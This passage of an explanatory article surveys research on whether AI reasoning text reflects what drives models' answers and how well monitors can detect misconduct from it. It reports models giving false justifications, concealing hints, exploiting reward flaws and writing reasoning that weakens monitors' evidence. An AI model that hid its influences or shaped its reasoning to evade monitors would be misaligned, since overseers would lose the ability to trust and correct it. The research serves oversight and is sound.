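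On MMLU questions, which mainly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from early on, while the reader became accurate only later. On the harder GPQA questions, all three started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured how much faster the reader's accuracy rose than the probe's. A figure near zero means the text and the activations become informative at about the same rate.

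| | MMLU | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

When R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe predicted R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning started. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, by contrast, R1 first favoured the answer that was right for an older version, then wrote at step 38 that the question concerned Python 3. The answer favoured in its text and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

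Boppana and colleagues call reasoning like the first example performative, but that doesn't mean every "wait" is. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe began at 90% confidence or more and never fell below it. Changes of direction, such as reconsidering an option or suddenly realising something, were less than half as frequent per step in these responses as in the others. But the researchers found no consistent order between changes in the text and changes in the probe. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations tended to come after shifts in the probe, while for GPT-OSS they tended to come before.

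Much of the later text was unnecessary for getting the answer. When the researchers stopped R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, it used 68% fewer tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of its accuracy. On GPQA, which has harder questions, stopping at 80% confidence halved the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which a model's answer settles. They cut three models' reasoning after every sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence in it. They called the sentence that produced the largest rise in confidence the commitment boundary. Finding one proves little by itself, because every chain of reasoning has a largest rise, but confidence usually jumped instead of building up gradually. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest.

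The boundary came 13–23% of the way through the reasoning for Gemma 4 and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the task. The second range includes the 49% that Okcu and colleagues found for gpt-oss-20b's moves in a grid world. Before the boundary, models often assigned some confidence to one or more other answers and then dropped them. After it, their reasoning still included hedges and rechecks, but their confidence stayed high.

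Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, which means that it is produced by the process but has no effect on it. To test this, they changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. This is how often the final answer survived:

| Share of numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
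| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Damage before the boundary was clearly worse, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. When the researchers damaged the later text, the model still had all its earlier working, whereas when they damaged the earlier text, they also removed everything after it. Changing half the later numbers still altered 28% of the answers, so the later text can affect the answer, and "epiphenomenal" is too strong a word for it.

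The study also covers only questions for which reasoning made a large difference. The researchers dropped those that the model answered correctly without reasoning, and those for which reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. The boundary positions therefore don't cover the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the answer was settled almost from the start.

Reasoning text that leaves the answer unchanged may still have been a real check. Someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total learns that the first total was probably right, and would have changed it if the second had been different. To show that a model isn't really checking, researchers would need to give it a wrong intermediate answer and see whether it corrects the error. Stopping the reasoning early saves tokens and lowers accuracy only slightly, which shows that checks rarely change the answer,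 but the few answers they do correct may be important.

A model can settle early on a wrong answer. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined the mistakes of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. In 33.8% of these mistakes, the wrong option was already ahead halfway through the reasoning and stayed ahead at each later checkpoint.

Two experiments suggest that probes sometimes detect something that influences the answer, not just signs of it that have no effect. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) removed the activations' component in the direction of the answer. This changed whether the answer was correct in 55% of cases for one combination of model and task, though the effect was smaller for others. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that a probe could predict the final answer before the reasoning began, and that pushing the activations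 in the probe's direction changed the answer.

When this push led to a wrong answer, the model sometimes made up facts that supported it. In other cases the facts it gave, true or false, didn't support the answer. Like the choice blindness experiments on people, these results don't show how often ordinary reasoning works this way.

### Training for more faithful reasoning

Anthropic expected that training Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems would make it depend more on its reasoning, and so might lead it to write down more of what influences it. The training rewarded only correct results. The rate at which Claude mentioned hints at first rose by 63% of its starting value on MMLU questions and 41% on GPQA questions. It then levelled off at 28% and 20%, despite much more training.

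Developers can also reward the reasoning directly. Zaman and Srivastava describe a method that trains models to say when they exploit a flaw in their reward. They point out that its tests closely resembled its training examples, so the method may only have taught models to mention a particular kind of trick.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the reward alone and change how the model learns from it. They want information from the question to reach the answer by way of the written reasoning. For that, the reasoning must be sufficient, so that someone could work out the answer from it. It must be necessary, so that changing it would change the answer. And it must be complete, so that once we know the reasoning, the question tells us nothing more about the answer. If *P* is the prompt, *C* the chain of thought and *A* the answer, completeness means that

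$$I(P;A\mid C)\approx 0$$

where *I* is the information that *P* and *A* share once *C* is known. A hint that changes the answer without changing the reasoning violates this condition.

Jia and colleagues tested four methods on models with between 1 and 12 billion parameters. One prevents the answer from drawing directly on the question while the model's weights are being updated. Another leaves the computation unchanged but stops training from strengthening the direct connection between question and answer. In one task, the model had to repair faulty code and was rewarded for passing tests it could see. It could cheat by writing a table of the expected results while its reasoning described a genuine repair. The researchers report that their methods made such shortcuts more visible in the reasoning and, in some settings, made models less likely to follow wrong hints.

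Different measures of faithfulness can disagree. When a hint changed its answer, Qwen3-8B mentioned the hint 89% of the time, compared with 54% for a smaller version of R1. But the smaller R1 scored higher on one measure of how much a model's answer depends on its reasoning, so a model can rely more on its written reasoning while revealing less in it about what influenced the answer.

The three conditions also leave a gap, which Zaman and Srivastava's objection helps to expose. Even when an influence is forced to pass through the written reasoning, the reasoning may not mention it. Suppose the boss's note makes the purchasing agent write a one-sided case for B, and that case alone determines the order. The reasoning is then sufficient, necessary and complete by these definitions, even if it never mentions the note.

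In research on training, "faithful" can also mean that each reasoning step is well supported. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) penalises reasoning steps that lack support and gives credit for sound partial work. It reports fewer made-up claims, with equal or better accuracy. This addresses false justifications, but a chain of well-supported steps can still leave out what led the model to look for them.

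Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose treating faithful reasoning as consistency between what a model does and how it describes what it does. Training can improve consistency by changing either the behaviour or the description. Suppose a purchasing agent favours the first supplier on the list but cites only price and delivery as its reasons. It could learn to write that it favours the first supplier, which would give the manager a more accurate account of a bad habit. Or it could learn to ignore the order of the list, which would make its original account true.

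## How well does written reasoning predict what an agent will do?

A chain of thought can leave out one cause of a decision and still reveal what the decision will be. Suppose a purchasing agent writes that it will order from supplier C because C can deliver by Friday, even though C has no licence. C's place at the top of the list also influenced the agent, but it doesn't mention this. A manager who reads the reasoning in time can still stop the order. A more complete account might predict less well, since agents don't always act on the judgements they state.

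Researchers call this usefulness to an observer "monitorability". In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues repeat an earlier definition, under which a model is monitorable to the extent that an observer can tell specific things about its conduct, such as whether it will do harm. The observer, or monitor, is often another language model. For example, a model that writes that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without writing this down (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

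### What a written intention tells the reader

In an invented example, a purchasing agent does something harmful in 2% of its runs. It writes down a harmful intention in 60% of those runs and in 1% of the others, perhaps because it considers an unlicensed supplier and then decides against it. In 10,000 runs, we would expect these numbers:

| | Harmful runs | Harmless runs | Share that are harmful |
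|---|---|---|---|
| Intention written | 120 | 98 | 55% |
| No intention written | 80 | 9,702 | 0.8% |
| All runs | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |

The 55% comes from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{written}) = \frac{0.02\times 0.60}{0.02\times 0.60 + 0.98\times 0.01} \approx 0.55$$

A written intention to do harm therefore raises the probability of harm from 2% to about 55%, while the absence of one lowers it only to about 0.8%. A manager who investigates only the runs with a written intention has to check just 218, and she finds 120 of the harmful runs but misses the other 80.

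If the agent wrote down its intention in only 20% of harmful runs, finding a written intention would still raise the probability of harm to 29%. Finding none would lower it only to 1.6%, barely below the estimate without reading the reasoning.

### Comparing the reasoning with the actions

OpenAI's description of monitorability covers what a monitor can detect from reasoning and actions together. An agent could count as highly monitorable under this description because its actions alone reveal what it is doing, even if its reasoning were useless. To find out what the reasoning adds, researchers need to compare a monitor that sees both with one that sees only the actions.

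They also need to count false alarms, since a monitor that flags every run catches all the harmful ones. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released code for a score called g-mean², along with most of the datasets that OpenAI uses to measure monitorability. The g-mean is the geometric mean of two rates, so its square is their product:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = P(\text{flagged}\mid\text{harmful})\times P(\text{not flagged}\mid\text{harmless})$$

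A perfect monitor scores 1. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, as does one that flags nothing, and tossing a coin scores 0.25.

Suppose a monitor that reads only the purchasing agent's actions catches 100 of its 200 harmful runs, with no false alarms, and one that reads only its written intentions catches 120. The gain from reading both depends on how many harmful runs both monitors catch. If they share 90, a monitor that reads both catches 130, but if they share only 30, it catches 190.

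| What the monitor reads | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs cleared | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 50% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Reasoning only | 60% | 99% | 0.59 |
| Both, with 90 runs in common | 65% | 99% | 0.64 |
| Both, with 30 runs in common | 95% | 99% | 0.94 |

The agent also writes its reasoning before it acts, an advantage that this comparison leaves out. A monitor that sees only actions may detect a bad order after the supplier has shipped the goods.

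The table assumes that the monitor flags a run whenever either source reveals a violation. Real monitors sometimes miss violations, and extra text can make them miss more. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian magazine article, the UK AI Security Institute had OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra check records of violations that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had committed in a simulation. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning.

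A convincing justification can lead a reader to overlook a violation, but OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain why the monitor did worse or how many records the comparison covered. The two models also belong to the same family and may share blind spots. The miss rates alone don't show that the monitor became worse at telling violations from harmless runs, because it may also have raised fewer false alarms. Exame reports that other researchers found cases where reading the reasoning exposed problems that a monitor missed when it saw only the actions. Since the reasoning can help or hurt, anyone who relies on a monitor should test it with and without the reasoning.

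### When a model has to write to think

A general reason to expect reasoning to be informative on difficult tasks is that a model can do only so much computation per token. On hard problems, it therefore uses the chain of thought as what *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) calls a scratchpad.

According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), when a task needs a long enough series of dependent steps, a transformer (the design behind nearly all leading models) has to pass information it uses through its written text. People might still not understand that text, because a model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings. In practice, models have a strong tendency to use words in the normal way because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

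In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI models, tested the argument with a harder version of the hint test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B. Each model received mathematics problems that it had failed in all ten attempts, together with a clue to the answer. The model had to supply each answer itself, as a whole number, so it had little chance of guessing correctly. If it got one right, it had almost certainly used the clue.

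The 131 clues ranged from stating the answer outright to posing a puzzle. One puzzle was an email about a donkey eating a piece of pasta, and the model had to work out the pasta's original length. METR measured the probability each model gave to a clue's correct solution when it couldn't write anything first. If the probability was 1% or less, METR counted the clue as requiring written reasoning.

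Models used such clues in 21,272 runs. METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue, and even those may have been labelling errors. The models did much worse on a stricter standard, which required them to say that they were using a clue. In METR's example, a model claims that it saw some numbers in a dream, then does exactly the sums the clue calls for. Its explanation of where the numbers came from is false, but a reader can still follow the calculation to the answer.

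METR then had another model, OpenAI's o3, judge whether each solution had relied on a clue. METR gave o3 the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't, which gives a g-mean² of about 0.96. It caught 99% even when the clue was so simple that the model solving the problem didn't need to write anything to understand it. Models often fail to mention simple clues, so this is the clearest evidence that a reader can detect an influence from reasoning that doesn't mention it. For example, a reader may notice that a solution reaches the right number without deriving it.

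These rates would affect the manager's beliefs differently from those in the purchasing example. METR's detector would be much better at clearing runs than at proving misconduct. If 2% of runs used a clue, only about 35% of the detector's alarms would be correct, because it would also flag 3.8% of the innocent runs, which are far more numerous. But a run that it cleared would have only about a 0.015% chance of having used a clue.

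The detector's task may have been easier than it looks. The clue runs used problems that the model always failed on its own, while the comparison runs used problems it had solved at least once in ten attempts. The detector could see the problem, so it might have distinguished the runs partly by how hard the problem was. The models also ignored most clues by default. METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make them use clues reliably, and that prompt may also have made them mention the clues more often.

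Following a clue is also only a stand-in for the behaviour that worries developers. METR suggests that planning sabotage is complicated enough for a model to benefit from writing it out. That seems plausible for a plan with many steps, but a purchasing agent may need no more reasoning to pick an unlicensed supplier than to pick a licensed one.

### How training changes what a model must write

If written reasoning is most revealing when a model can't do without it, it should become less revealing as the model learns to do more without writing. Wang, Low and colleagues studied how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and data written by other models affect how much a model can do without writing. They also studied controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning should look like. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that the study covered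 OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

On the pretraining side, they found that models do better without written reasoning when their base model has lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*, then over *N* tokens

$$\ln(\text{perplexity}) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

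A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scores about 0.99 on text from OpenAI's own code, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a more recent model about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms averaged over tokens, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

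A model that predicts text better plausibly needs to write out less of its reasoning. It predicts each token in a single pass, so to predict what follows "17 × 24 =" it has to do the multiplication within that pass. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents evidence that lower perplexity, meaning better prediction, is strongly correlated with less need for written reasoning. Newer models usually differ from older ones in several ways at once, so a correlation across models can't show how much of the change comes from perplexity alone.

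Some architectural changes have the same effect. A looped transformer, for instance, passes its activations through some of the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. The model can then take more steps without writing them down, which weakens the argument that a long series of steps must appear in the text.

Reinforcement learning and model-generated data affected the other measure and could make models better at controlling their reasoning. Models can already shape what they write to some extent, though OpenAI has seen this mostly in tests that instructed them to.

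Wang, Low and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The trends they describe come from ordinary efforts to build better models, even if no developer is trying to make reasoning less informative. Cost also favours models that are harder to monitor. Inc. Russia mentions earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with long reasoning sometimes matched a more powerful one with short reasoning. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power, which is expensive for a company that handles millions of requests.

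GPT-6 Astra already shows signs of this change. In March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. By September, it was reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability in Astra compared with earlier models, as Gizmodo noted. According to The Stack, OpenAI said that Astra often writes shorter reasoning that leaves out or weakens the evidence a monitor needs. OpenAI linked this to Astra's ability to do tasks without writing out its reasoning, and said it was confident that architectural changes weren't the cause. That claim is hard to assess given the November finding that some architectural changes increase this ability. Both can be true if the changes in Astra were of a different kind or had little effect.

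### What the two proxies leave out

Wang, Low and colleagues call both of the November measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out its reasoning, as DeepSeek R1 did at length on questions whose answers it had settled at the start. METR's detector caught 99% of the runs in which a model used a clue simple enough to use without writing anything. Those models dated from 2025, and later ones may write less, but the result shows that being able to work without written reasoning doesn't by itself make a model's conduct hard to detect.

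Controllability has a similar weakness as a proxy. A model that can change the style of its reasoning when asked may never do so to hide anything. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor in some tests. The forecast that prediction will get harder therefore rests more on a plausible mechanism and Astra's lower monitorability than on the proxies.

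Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the study, takes the forecast seriously enough to want limits on development. The Vanguard USA reports that he has proposed a ceiling, based partly on perplexity, that developers would agree not to cross until they reach a milestone such as finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He concedes that developers measure perplexity on different data, and that written reasoning makes models more capable without lowering their perplexity.

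Developers may also be able to train models to write more informative reasoning. Rewarding reasoning that passes a monitor is risky, because the model may learn to leave out whatever the monitor flags. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that instead rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor. The method improved monitorability in all three models it was tried on whose reasoning had become less monitorable. In models whose reasoning had not been degraded, it made monitors and probes better at predicting unsafe responses.

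This kind of training targets prediction, and a model can improve at that without giving better explanations. If the purchasing agent learns to write "I'm going to order from C" at the start of its reasoning, the text predicts the order very well. The manager can then stop the order in time, but she still doesn't know that C's place on the list influenced it.
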